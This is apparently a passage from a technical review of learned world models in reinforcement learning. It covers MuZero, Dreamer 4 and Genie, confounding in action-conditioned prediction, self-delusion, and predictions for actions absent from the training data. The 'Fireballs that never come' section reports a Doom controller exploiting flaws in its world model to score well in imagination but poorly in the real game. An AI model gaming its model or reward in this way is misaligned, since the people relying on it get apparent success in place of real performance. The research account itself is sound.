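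Search helped less in Atari. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, and MuZero played well even with one simulation, which amounts to taking the policy network's top-ranked action. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy network has learned most of what the search would find. Searching during training mattered more. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, too few to try every action, and larger searches led to much higher scores.

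### Dreamer 4 and the diamond test

Hafner and colleagues set Dreamer 4 the task of obtaining a diamond in Minecraft after learning only from recorded human play, with no practice in the real environment. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep enough to find one.

After learning to imitate the players, the agent practised inside the world model, running one imagined rollout from each recorded context. It received a reward for completing the current task and a penalty for straying far from the imitated behaviour. Hafner and colleagues tested the result in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world with an empty inventory. A fixed list of prompts helped the agent by telling it which item to go for next.

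| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the language and vision model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, plus practice in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of imagined practice. Imagined practice raised the success rate for iron pickaxes by 12 percentage points and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes, but it made almost no difference to the easier items. Building the policy on a network that had already learned to predict the game helped more, raising the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% with plain imitation to 16.9%. The diamond result rests on seven games out of 1,000, which is weak evidence by itself, but the iron pickaxe results support the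 same conclusion.

All of this still took a lot of compute in absolute terms. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. On a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, the finished world model generates 21 frames per second, about the same speed as Minecraft itself, which runs at 20. For Minecraft alone, practising in the real game would have been easier. The experiment is a stand-in for settings such as robotics, where running a half-trained policy in the real world is slow or unsafe.

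Imagined practice is useful only if the model responds correctly to actions. Hafner and colleagues checked this by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft world models. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. Oasis took the player's actions as input, but after the player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that were likely but that nobody had built.

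### Forecasts and strict counterfactuals

Hafner and colleagues call these human-controlled rollouts "counterfactual", a common term in work on world models. Rawat distinguishes two meanings. In the looser sense, a counterfactual is a forecast of what would happen under a different policy. In the strict sense, it is what would have happened on a particular past occasion if the agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same, including the chance events that really occurred.

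A bet on a fair coin shows the difference. The agent bets on heads, and the coin lands tails. A world model restarted from just before the toss with the action "bet on tails" simulates a new toss, so it gives a 0.5 probability of winning. The strict counterfactual keeps the original toss, so a bet on tails would have won with probability 1, assuming that the bet doesn't influence the coin.

Buesing and colleagues compute strict counterfactuals by inferring the hidden chance events from what was observed, replacing the action, and replaying the episode with those events held fixed. This takes more than a model of p(outcome | action). Imagine a betting machine that ignores the player's choice and pays out at random in half of all rounds. The probability of winning is 0.5 for either bet, exactly as with the coin. Yet in a round that the player lost, switching bets would have changed nothing.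 An action-conditioned model could learn the probabilities of both games perfectly and still contain nothing to tell them apart. Buesing and colleagues therefore use a structural causal model, which computes the outcome from the action and a separate variable for chance:

outcome = f(action, chance)

The two kinds of prediction agree on average. Over many tosses, the coin lands tails half the time, so always betting on tails would have won half the bets. Buesing and colleagues prove that this holds for any correct model. Their method trains a policy on replays of situations inferred from real records, which helps when a model captures the mechanics of the world accurately but predicts poorly which situations arise. The method improved results in a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the agent sees only a small part of the board at a time.

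Dreamer, MuZero and Genie forecast what would follow a supplied action. This is the right quantity for planning, because the chance events that will affect the outcome haven't happened yet. A strict counterfactual is for looking back, for example to decide whether a particular loss was due to a bad choice or bad luck.

### Errors grow with the length of the rollout

In a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the input to the next, and so does any error in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for how fast this can get out of hand. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error already there by at most L. After H steps, the total is at most

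ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error bound is about 0.32 after 15 steps and 11.6 after 50. If L is below 1, old errors shrink and the total stays bounded. At L = 0.9, for example, it never exceeds 0.1. These are worst cases, but they show why a model that is very accurate one step ahead can be useless fifty steps ahead.

Actual models differ considerably in how quickly their errors grow. In the test environments of *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model's error was low at first but grew exponentially with rollout length, while the errors of three others grew more gradually. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a comparison model's predictions of robot tasks began to drift at step 50. By step 100, they were severely corrupted in all three examples from one of the benchmarks.

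A planner makes the model's errors more harmful because it looks for actions with high predicted reward, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The more options it tries, the more such mistakes it can find. This may be why more search sometimes hurts. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that extra simulations kept improving MuZero's play in Go, but made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the number reached the thousands. It suggests accumulated errors as a possible cause.

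One remedy is to keep rollouts short. Dreamer stops after 15 steps and uses its value network to estimate the rewards beyond that point. The value network also makes errors, but it doesn't feed them back into further predictions. Another remedy is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead with one that needs a single step. The multi-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

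Long rollouts can still work. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes them workable by using an ensemble of 100 models, compared with 5 in a well-known earlier method, and by changing the networks to limit how far each step can move the prediction. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses a training method designed to reduce accumulated error, and its robot policies improved as their imagined rollouts got longer, at least within the range tested. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that several such remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

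### How long planning takes

The other limit is the amount of computation each imagined step takes. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a typical planner for a robot arm. The planner samples many action sequences at random, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and compares the results with an image of the goal. It then samples again near the best sequences. After several rounds, the robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planning starts over. Each real action requires many rollouts, which is impractical with a slow model.

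Many large video models are slow because they build each frame by removing noise in repeated passes. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a planner that spends 90–95% of its running time on rollouts from such a model and takes at least 3 seconds per decision. DriftWorld's own model generates its frames in one pass. *Valdi* (2026) and LeWM, the comparison model in *LeWAM* (2026), save time by predicting compact latent states. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) keeps a large video model and spreads the work over several processors. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, compares planning in V-JEPA 2's latent space with planning by generating images. The tasks and hardware vary, so the times below give only a rough idea of the range.

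| Planner | Time | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, in *From Generation to Simulation* | About 4 minutes | One action |
| V-JEPA 2's latent planner, in the same survey | About 16 seconds | One action |
| *Cosmos Policy* with search | 4.9 seconds on eight H100s | Choosing among 8 short action sequences |
| AVDC, a diffusion model tested by Lu and colleagues | 106 seconds | Rolling out 50 proposals |
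| DriftWorld | 0.9 seconds | Rolling out 50 proposals |
| LeWM, in *LeWAM* | 0.73 seconds | One plan in a puzzle task |
| *Valdi* | Under 0.1 seconds on one RTX 4080 | One plan, reaching 15 environment steps ahead |

Without search, Cosmos Policy produces an action sequence in 0.16 to 0.61 seconds on one H100 in simulated tasks, so most of its delay when it does search comes from comparing alternatives. Speed alone doesn't make a world model useful for planning. Lu and colleagues used world models to choose among actions proposed by a policy in a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. DriftWorld raised the overlap between block and target from 0.635 without planning to 0.772, while an equally fast model with a simpler training objective reached only 0.639.

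Because the action is a free input, each query takes little computation, but the planner still has to decide which actions to try. Newer systems save time by predicting good ones. *LeWAM* adds an action-proposing component to a latent world model, which cuts the time per plan in the puzzle task from 731 to 16.3 milliseconds. In the block-pushing task, it succeeded 94.7% of the time with goals 25 steps away, against 68.7% for LeWM's random sampling. At 100 steps, the figures were 43.3% and 2.7%. *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines a single proposal instead of testing a population, and needs 1.9–5.6% of the computation that LeWM uses for planning. Both systems reintroduce a prediction of the agent's action alongside the world model, and the planner can revise it.

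## Does supplying an action to the model predict what taking it would do?

An action-conditioned model does not always predict what taking an action would do. It learns from records in which some policy chose the actions, so it learns which outcomes followed each action when that policy chose it. A planner treats the same prediction as the outcome that would follow if the agent took the action now, whatever the reason for taking it. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) gives a medical example in which a model could learn that leaving the hospital makes a patient more likely to be healthy. The records would support this because doctors discharge people who have recovered, but sending a patient home with untreated pneumonia would not cure them.

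### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning means predicting an outcome from the fact that an action occurred, written p(outcome | action). Intervening means setting the action regardless of what would normally have caused it, written p(outcome | do(action)). The two can differ when there is a confounder, something the model does not see that influenced both the action and the outcome in the data. In the hospital, the confounder is the patient's health before discharge. With u for the confounder, the formulas are

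p(outcome | action) = Σᵤ p(u | action) × p(outcome | action, u)

p(outcome | do(action)) = Σᵤ p(u) × p(outcome | action, u)

Conditioning and intervention differ only in the weight given to each value of u. Conditioning uses the probability of u given the action, since the action counts as evidence about u, while intervention uses the probability u had before anyone acted.

The training loss compares predictions with recorded outcomes, given the recorded actions, so a perfectly trained model reproduces p(outcome | action) under the behaviour policy, whereas planning requires p(outcome | do(action)).

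*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a small proof that more data of the same kind cannot close this gap. A demonstrator sees a fair coin hidden from the model, and picks action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. In the first environment, the outcome equals the action. In the second, it equals the coin, and the action has no effect. Both environments produce the same records, half with action 0 and outcome 0, and half with action 1 and outcome 1. But if someone sets the action to 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second. Both actions are common in the records, so this is a separate problem from actions missing from the data.

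The records often leave out relevant factors. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording all of them can be expensive or impossible.

### The bear in the forest

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can stay at home, for a reward of 0.6, or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. The agent sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

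Suppose the agent made the right choice in the forest 90% of the time, as in one of their experiments. Out of 100 visits, it met 50 teddies and hugged 45 of them, and it met 50 grizzlies and hugged 5. The average reward for a hug was therefore

(45 × 1 + 5 × (−0.5)) / 50 = 0.85

Now train a model that takes in the two actions, "visit" and then "hug", but not the bear. It will predict 0.85, because 90% of the recorded hugs went to teddies. An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets will find a grizzly half the time, so the true value of the plan is

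0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

The best policy in the forest is to look at the bear first, then hug a teddy or run from a grizzly. It earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

| Plan | Prediction of the model that does not see the bear | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visit and hug | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Visit and run | 0 | 0 |
| Visit, look, then hug or run | The model has no input for this plan | 0.5 |

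A planner that relies on the model will go to the forest, although no policy there earns as much as staying at home. The figure of 0.85 is the correct average reward for the recorded hugs. Half of the recorded visits ended in a hug and half in running away, so the old policy earned an average of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.425, per visit. The prediction fails when the agent hugs for a different reason than before.

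The size of the error depends on how well the agent behaved. If the agent had hugged at random, the model would correctly predict 0.25. If it had always chosen correctly, the model would predict 1, and if it had been wrong 90% of the time, −0.35. This kind of model therefore gets worse at predicting the value of a hug as the agent learns to treat bears sensibly. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest, computed the model that each would produce, and likewise found that the models were too optimistic when the policy was good and too pessimistic when it was bad.

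### MuZero in random environments

MuZero's model has the same problem. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the predicted value as the expected later reward given the observations so far and the actions that follow. But in a recorded game, MuZero chose the second of those actions after seeing a new observation. If chance affected that observation, the observation is a confounder, like the bear.

In chess and Go this does no harm, because the present position and the moves determine every later position. In a random environment, the value can be wrong from the second imagined action onward. It is still sound after the first, because the model has the same observations that MuZero had when it chose that action.

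Rezende and colleagues found that MuZero nevertheless performed "surprisingly well" in random environments, and they examined its search trees to find out why. In the forest example, the value after "visit" alone is correct and lower than the value of staying at home, so the search is less likely to go further down that branch. MuZero's policy prediction also steers the search towards usual actions. If teddies are rarer than grizzlies, the usual action after a visit is to run, so the search is slower to reach the inflated value of a hug. Because the search averages the values of all positions examined in a branch, the correct early value loses its influence only after many simulations. Adding chance outcomes to the tree also helps, since a tree with more branches is shallower for the same number of simulations. These effects limit how much the search relies on the wrong values but don't correct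 the model, and a longer search can undo part of the benefit.

MuZero's model has other weaknesses that are easy to confuse with this one. According to *λ-models* (2023), the way MuZero trains its value function is biased in random environments even when the model is correct. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero in three deterministic, fully observed environments, where the bear problem cannot arise. The model was still less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that collected the data. Here too, the policy prediction helped by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate.

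### Conditioning on the intended action

One repair is to have the model generate the whole next observation, bear included, before the planner picks the next action. This is correct but slow when the observations are images. Rezende and colleagues propose a cheaper one: give the model a variable z that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. Whatever the agent saw can influence the action only through z. Once z is known, the action therefore gives no further evidence about the bear, and the model can compute

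p(outcome | do(action)) = Σ_z p(z) × p(outcome | z, action)

Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. A convenient choice for z is the intended action, the one the policy selected before random exploration occasionally replaced it.

To see it work, suppose the agent in the forest always intended the right action, and its 10% of mistakes came from exploration. The model learns that the intention is "hug" half the time and "run" half the time. It also learns that a hug pays 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. The value of deciding in advance to hug is then

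0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

as it should be. The planner can also consider following the intention, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. Both are below 0.6, so the agent stays at home. The exploration is essential, because without it the records would contain no case of the agent hugging a bear when it intended to run.

In an imagined rollout, the model draws z from its learned probabilities before the planner picks the action. With two possible actions, z takes up one bit, far less than an image of a bear. The method also works when the recorded policy was bad, since the planner can do the opposite of what the agent intended. But the model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the earlier actions and z. To evaluate a policy that depends on anything else, an engineer has to collect new data and retrain the model.

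Rezende and colleagues tested the repair in several small worlds. In the forest task, they used expectimax, a search that averages over chance events and picks the best action. The search consistently chose the forest with the uncorrected model but chose to stay at home with the corrected one. They also trained a policy entirely inside each model, using records in which the agent was right 90% of the time. With the uncorrected model, the agent expected more than 0.6 and earned less. With the corrected model, it earned 0.6, as predicted.

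MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man whose ghosts move partly at random, was a harder test. Rezende and colleagues trained all models on games played by the same policy. The uncorrected model led to visibly lower scores with both expectimax and a MuZero-style search. With the corrected model, the MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the one that played the training games.

The last test used a 3D T-shaped maze where food appears at random at the left or right end. A well-trained agent that can see the food turns towards it, so in its recorded runs a turn in either direction usually leads to food. The researchers gave each model three starting frames that did not show where the food was. The uncorrected model generated food too often, while the corrected model, which used the policy's action probabilities as z, generated it about half the time. When the researchers supplied the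 values of z from a real run, along with matching actions, food appeared consistently, which confirms that z contained information about the food's location.

### A model that takes its own action as evidence

A joint model can have the same problem when it acts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, study sequence models, such as language models, that learn from an expert's behaviour and then generate their own actions. If such a model conditions on an action it has just generated, it makes inferences that would be justified only if the expert had chosen the action. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

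Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records that show the chosen box and its contents but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, where each box has probability ½ of being the one.

If the model picks box 1 and conditions on that choice, Bayes' rule gives

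p(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same for box 2. But the model picked box 1 without knowing where the prize was, so the choice is equally likely in both cases. Treating it as an intervention removes the two factors:

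p(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½ / (½ + ½) = ½

The predicted chance of a prize is now ½, which is correct. If the box turns out to contain a frog, it follows from this second calculation that the prize is in box 2. The first calculation gave a frog zero probability, so applying Bayes' rule after seeing one would mean dividing zero by zero.

Self-delusion can also persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as evidence, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes

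(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

That is higher than the initial 1/5, even though the pull failed. Leaving out the evidence from the pull gives

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls with conditioning, the model settled mainly on a wrong arm. In three runs with intervention, it tried more arms at first and mostly pulled the best one by the end.

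Ortega and colleagues note that in control theory and reinforcement learning, the action is an index that selects one distribution from a family, so it carries no evidence about hidden facts. This is true if the family is correct, as with a textbook equation for a pole on a cart. But a network that learned the family from the expert's records predicts a prize with certainty for both "open box 1" and "open box 2", even when the action is treated as a free input.

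Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires the expert to be available during training. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that choice. The model thus learns from histories that contain its own uninformed actions. With only a fixed set of recordings, this method fails as soon as the model picks a different action from the expert, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may start with the model's action but come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called this offline case an open problem and suggested that a solution would need explicit assumptions about the confounder.

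### When the two readings agree

Conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when the action tells the model nothing it doesn't already know about what each action would lead to. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves this for one step:

p(next state | history, action) = p(next state | history, do(action))

for every action that has some chance of occurring in the data, provided no hidden factor links the action to the outcome once the history is known. An engineer can satisfy this condition by giving the model everything the policy saw, or by collecting data with random actions.

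Hidden causes are harmless as long as they affect only the outcome. If the corridor has an oily patch that neither the robot nor the model can detect, the patch changes how often the wheels slip but doesn't affect which way the robot chooses to drive, so the model learns the right average. If the robot can detect the oil and the model can't, the patch becomes a confounder. *WhatIf* lists several ways to handle this: exploring randomly, recording the policy's extra inputs, making assumptions about measurable stand-ins for the confounder, or modeling the confounding itself.

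*World Models* meets the condition because a random policy collected the data, so the actions did not depend on anything. Data collected with Ha and Schmidhuber's controller would also have met it, because the controller takes only the frame's code and the recurrent network's memory as input, and the model has both.

Dreamer meets this condition without random data because its actor and its world model use the same latent state. In an imagined rollout, any bear appears in the predicted state before the actor responds to it. The match is not quite perfect, because older records come from earlier versions of the networks, whose latent states may have contained details that the current one leaves out.

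MuZero meets the condition in deterministic games where it observes the whole position. The chance codes in its later version can extend this to games with chance. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* reports that the model learned 21 possible outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go. If the code identifies the random outcome, the model has the information that the policy responded to, which removes the confounder.

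Models trained on human play are more exposed to confounding, because players know things the recording doesn't show. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the case where a demonstrator sees a hidden variable that also affects what happens next, and the learner can estimate only the observational transition. Dreamer 4 generates video frame by frame, so chance events appear before the next action, as in earlier Dreamers. But Hafner and colleagues list its short memory as a limitation. A Minecraft player may remember a cave from ten minutes ago and turn towards it, and a model that has lost those frames could learn that turning tends to reveal caves. The player's goal is less of a problem, as long as it affects what happens only through the keys the player presses.

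It is unclear how much confounding matters in Dreamer 4. The model did well when a person tried 16 tasks inside it, which suggests that the effect is small for simple building and crafting, but the test was not designed to detect confounding. Expert data can also cause a cruder failure, which *AnyGoal* (2026) describes. When the situation nearly determines the action, the model may learn to predict the usual next frame and ignore the action it receives.

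### When the latent action contains the outcome

In the first Genie, the action can carry information about the outcome because the encoder infers the action partly from the next frame. During play, the user picks an action code before that frame exists.

Suppose such a model were trained on video of the corridor robot, with no record of its motor commands. When the robot tries to drive right and its wheels slip, the next frame shows it in the same place, so the encoder assigns the code for "did not move". The code for "moved right" is assigned only to successful moves, so the model shows a successful move whenever a user picks it. If the user picks it twice, the model always shows the robot driving two squares, but the real robot has only a 0.81 chance of doing that in two steps. A planner could exploit this by choosing codes that assume the wheels won't slip.

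Stochastic MuZero also infers chance codes from the next observation, but its search samples them from their learned probabilities and chooses only the actions. Genie uses one set of codes for both actions and chance, and the user chooses all of them.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified model in which every network is linear:

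next frame = present frame + change due to the action + other change

If the changes caused by the agent's actions and those caused by everything else are uncorrelated with the present frame, training provably amounts to principal component analysis of the two combined. This method keeps the directions in which data vary most. If only the actions change the picture and the code has the right size, the model recovers the actions without action labels. If passing cars alter the picture more than the robot's arm does, the code describes the cars. Random actions help here too, because correlations between what the agent sees and what it does weaken the code's link to the action.

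*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proved that an optimally trained linear model of this kind must include outside changes in its code if those changes vary in every direction. The decoder has to reproduce those changes, and the code is its only source of information about the next frame.

They then tested an existing latent action model on pairs of videos that show the same movement by two different-looking robots. They inferred the code from a first frame with one robot and a next frame with the other, then used the decoder to predict the next frame from the first frame and this code. The prediction looked more like the second robot, though it would have shown the first if the code had contained only the movement. Compared with normal predictions, it was 7.3 decibels worse at matching the first robot's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse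 at matching the second's. The experiment varied the robot's appearance, not a chance event, but it shows that these codes can contain information about the next frame that is unrelated to the action.

Other tests found less leakage. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) joined the beginning of one video to the end of another. Prediction error jumped at the cut for every model studied, whereas a code containing the entire next frame would have let the model predict the cut easily. Inspection also showed only minor leakage. This rules out copying the whole frame, but recording whether a wheel slipped or how a die landed takes only a few bits, so a code could contain that information and still pass the test.

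Genie's own measure of control doesn't settle the question either, because if the codes contained chance events, videos generated with random codes would also stray further from the real one. *CLAW* (2026) therefore adds a leakage score, which is 0 when the model predicts the correct next frame in a new context and 1 when the code merely copies the old one. A low score can also mislead, since one version of the model in *CLAW* scored low mainly because its predictions made little use of the code. In Genie's favour, Bruce and colleagues found that each code kept the same meaning across different images, which would be unlikely if the codes mostly recorded chance events.

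The most direct remedy is to label some of the actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, 2025) used videos of simulated walkers and runners with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. Training the codes with true actions for 2.5% of the data made the resulting policies perform 4.2 times as well on average. They reached almost half the score of a policy trained on all the labels. Lee and colleagues explain that such labels help by pushing the code to stay the same when only the surroundings differ. Their analysis also supports using image features that are less sensitive to the background.

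Nikulin and colleagues warn that when distractors are present, tightly limiting the code's size, as Genie does, can make the code capture background motion instead of the action, because the motion may be easier to encode. Before adding labels, they removed the codebook and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. A code that large can contain the true action along with much of the background, and a small decoder can then extract the action. This suits training a policy, but someone playing inside the model would have to choose the background motion too.

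## What can the model say about actions the agent never takes?

Confounding can make a model's predictions wrong even for actions that are common in its training data. A separate problem is that the model also accepts actions missing from the data and returns predictions for them, though there are no recorded outcomes to check those predictions against.

The support of a policy in a given situation is the set of actions that the policy has a non-zero chance of taking there. With the back-and-forth policy, the corridor robot always drives right after bumping into the left-hand wall, so its support at that moment contains only "right". Someone who has nothing but the robot's records can work out what follows an action by dividing two probabilities:

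p(observation | history, action) = p(action, observation | history) / p(action | history)

For "left", both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and the records leave the answer undefined.

### Why a network still returns an answer

A table of counts would have an empty cell for "left". A neural network has no empty cells, because it applies the same weights to whatever numbers stand for the action. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove how little the data can constrain the result. Suppose the policy π always picks the same action in the same situation x, and a network f(x, action) fits the records. Then

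h(x) = f(x, π(x))

fits them exactly as well, although it ignores the action. In the corridor, one network might predict a bump for "left" and no bump for "right", and another might predict no bump for either. If the robot only ever drives right in that situation, both networks have the same training loss.

The network's design and what it learned from similar situations determine which one training produces. Here the network has a good chance of predicting the result of "left" correctly, because the robot has just driven left into the same wall and a latent state that stores the robot's position would be the same at both moments. An unsupported prediction can therefore be correct, but it looks just like a supported one.

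### A model with a failure symbol

Baltieri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of environment model. The unrestricted model predicts observations for every possible sequence of future actions, while the support-restricted model does so only for sequences the agent might take. If the next action has a non-zero probability, the restricted model returns the quotient above. Otherwise, it returns a failure symbol, ⊥, and keeps returning it whatever actions come later.

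Their example shows how different the two models can be. An environment contains a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1. The action "reset" tosses the coin again, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin that is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, say 0.1. After a reset and a reading of 1, the coin shows 1 with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Each hold that gives another reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine:

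- reset, reading 1: odds 9 to 1, probability 0.9
- hold, reading 1: odds 81 to 1, probability 0.988
- hold, reading 1: odds 729 to 1, probability 0.9986

The chance that one more hold gives a 1 is 0.82 after the first of these histories, 0.890 after the second and 0.899 after the third. Because these predictions differ, an exact model needs a separate state for each history. The agent could in principle keep holding forever, so the unrestricted model needs infinitely many states.

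Now give the agent a fixed routine. It resets the coin, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more. Then it starts again with a reset. The process that this agent and the coin produce together has only five states:

| Readings since the last reset | Probability that the coin shows 1 | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Any that complete the routine | Irrelevant, because the agent is about to toss the coin again | Reset |
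| 1 | 0.9 | Hold |
| 0 | 0.1 | Hold |
| 1, then 1 | 0.988 | Hold |
| 0, then 1 | 0.5 | Hold |

The restricted environment model has these five states and a sixth for ⊥. It enters the sixth if someone asks about a hold when the agent would reset, or about a reset when the agent would hold. A model of the agent alone needs three states, one for each step of the routine.

The restricted model is small because of how the agent behaves. If the agent held instead of resetting even once in a million times, runs of holds of any length would be possible, and the restricted model would again need infinitely many states. But a recording of ordinary length would still contain hardly any long runs. A trained network therefore depends on how often an action occurs in the data, and a probability just above zero helps little.

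### What the joint model determines

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines the restricted environment model. Anyone who can predict what the agent and its environment will do together can also work out how the environment responds to each action the agent might take, by dividing the joint probability by the probability of that action. Two histories with the same joint predictions also have the same restricted predictions, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model, the one for ⊥.

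The joint model does not always determine the unrestricted model, because two environments that differ only in how they respond to actions the agent never takes produce the same joint process.

This affects what a researcher can conclude from a trained network's internal state. Suppose a network has learned from recordings of the coin agent, and a researcher finds five clusters in its activity that match the five rows of the table. The match doesn't show that the network has learned how the coin works, because five states are enough to reproduce the recordings, and a network with only those five cannot keep track of the coin through a long run of holds. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from rollouts may describe the policy and the environment together, without covering what other actions would do. To check whether the network covers them, the researcher would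 have to feed it unsupported actions and compare its predictions with the real environment. The network will return an ordinary prediction for each of these actions unless an engineer has built in something like ⊥.

### Fireballs that never come

Planners readily find actions for which the model's predictions are too favourable and unsupported by the training data. In the Doom experiment of *World Models*, an early controller moved in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting in some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Access to the recurrent network's memory also makes it easier for the controller to learn how to manipulate the model.

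A random policy collected the training data, so the data could include any move. But a policy that picks between two moves at random produces any particular run of 20 moves only about once in a million attempts. A controller that moves in a steady pattern therefore soon reaches situations that the training data barely covers.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising its temperature, which controls how random the sampled predictions are. At each temperature, they trained a controller inside the model, then measured its average survival time over 100 runs of the real game, each lasting at most 2,100 steps.

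| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the model but did slightly worse than random moves in the game. Clever movement does not explain all of this gap. At 0.10, the sampled predictions never switched to the outcome in which a monster fires, so the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did. This fault in how the model handles chance would have misled even a controller that made only ordinary moves.

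The score in the model falls with every rise in temperature, but the score in the real game peaks at a temperature of 1.15. The best temperature therefore can't be determined from the model's scores, and finding it requires tests in the real game.

### Illegal moves in MuZero

Unsupported actions come up whenever MuZero searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues use the rules of the game to exclude illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, which is the real position on the board. Deeper in the tree, MuZero has only hidden states, so it can't check whether a move is legal. Given a stone on an occupied point, the dynamics function still returns a reward and a next hidden state, although no training game contains such a move.

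These moves never occur in the training games, so the policy from MuZero's prediction function soon gives them almost no probability, and the search spends its simulations on other moves. This low probability serves roughly the same purpose as ⊥, but it is not a definite failure signal. The environment model takes the action as a free input, but the search needs a prediction of MuZero's own behaviour to keep that input within the support.

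### Robot models that predict success for failing actions

Engineers train robot world models mostly on successful demonstrations, so the data contain few cases of a gripper closing too loosely or dropping a cup. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 model configurations would predict failures anyway. They altered successful actions in one of six ways, such as a weak grip or an early release. AI judges, checked against human ratings, then decided whether the generated video still showed success. For models that take written instructions, the researchers described the same mistakes in text.

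Models showed the expected failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases, depending on the model. Among those that take motor commands, the smaller version of DreamDojo did best, at 48.7%. Further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot raised this model's task completion with normal actions from 14% to 92%, but it then showed the expected failure in only 23.1% of cases. The larger version scored 12.8% both before and after the same training.

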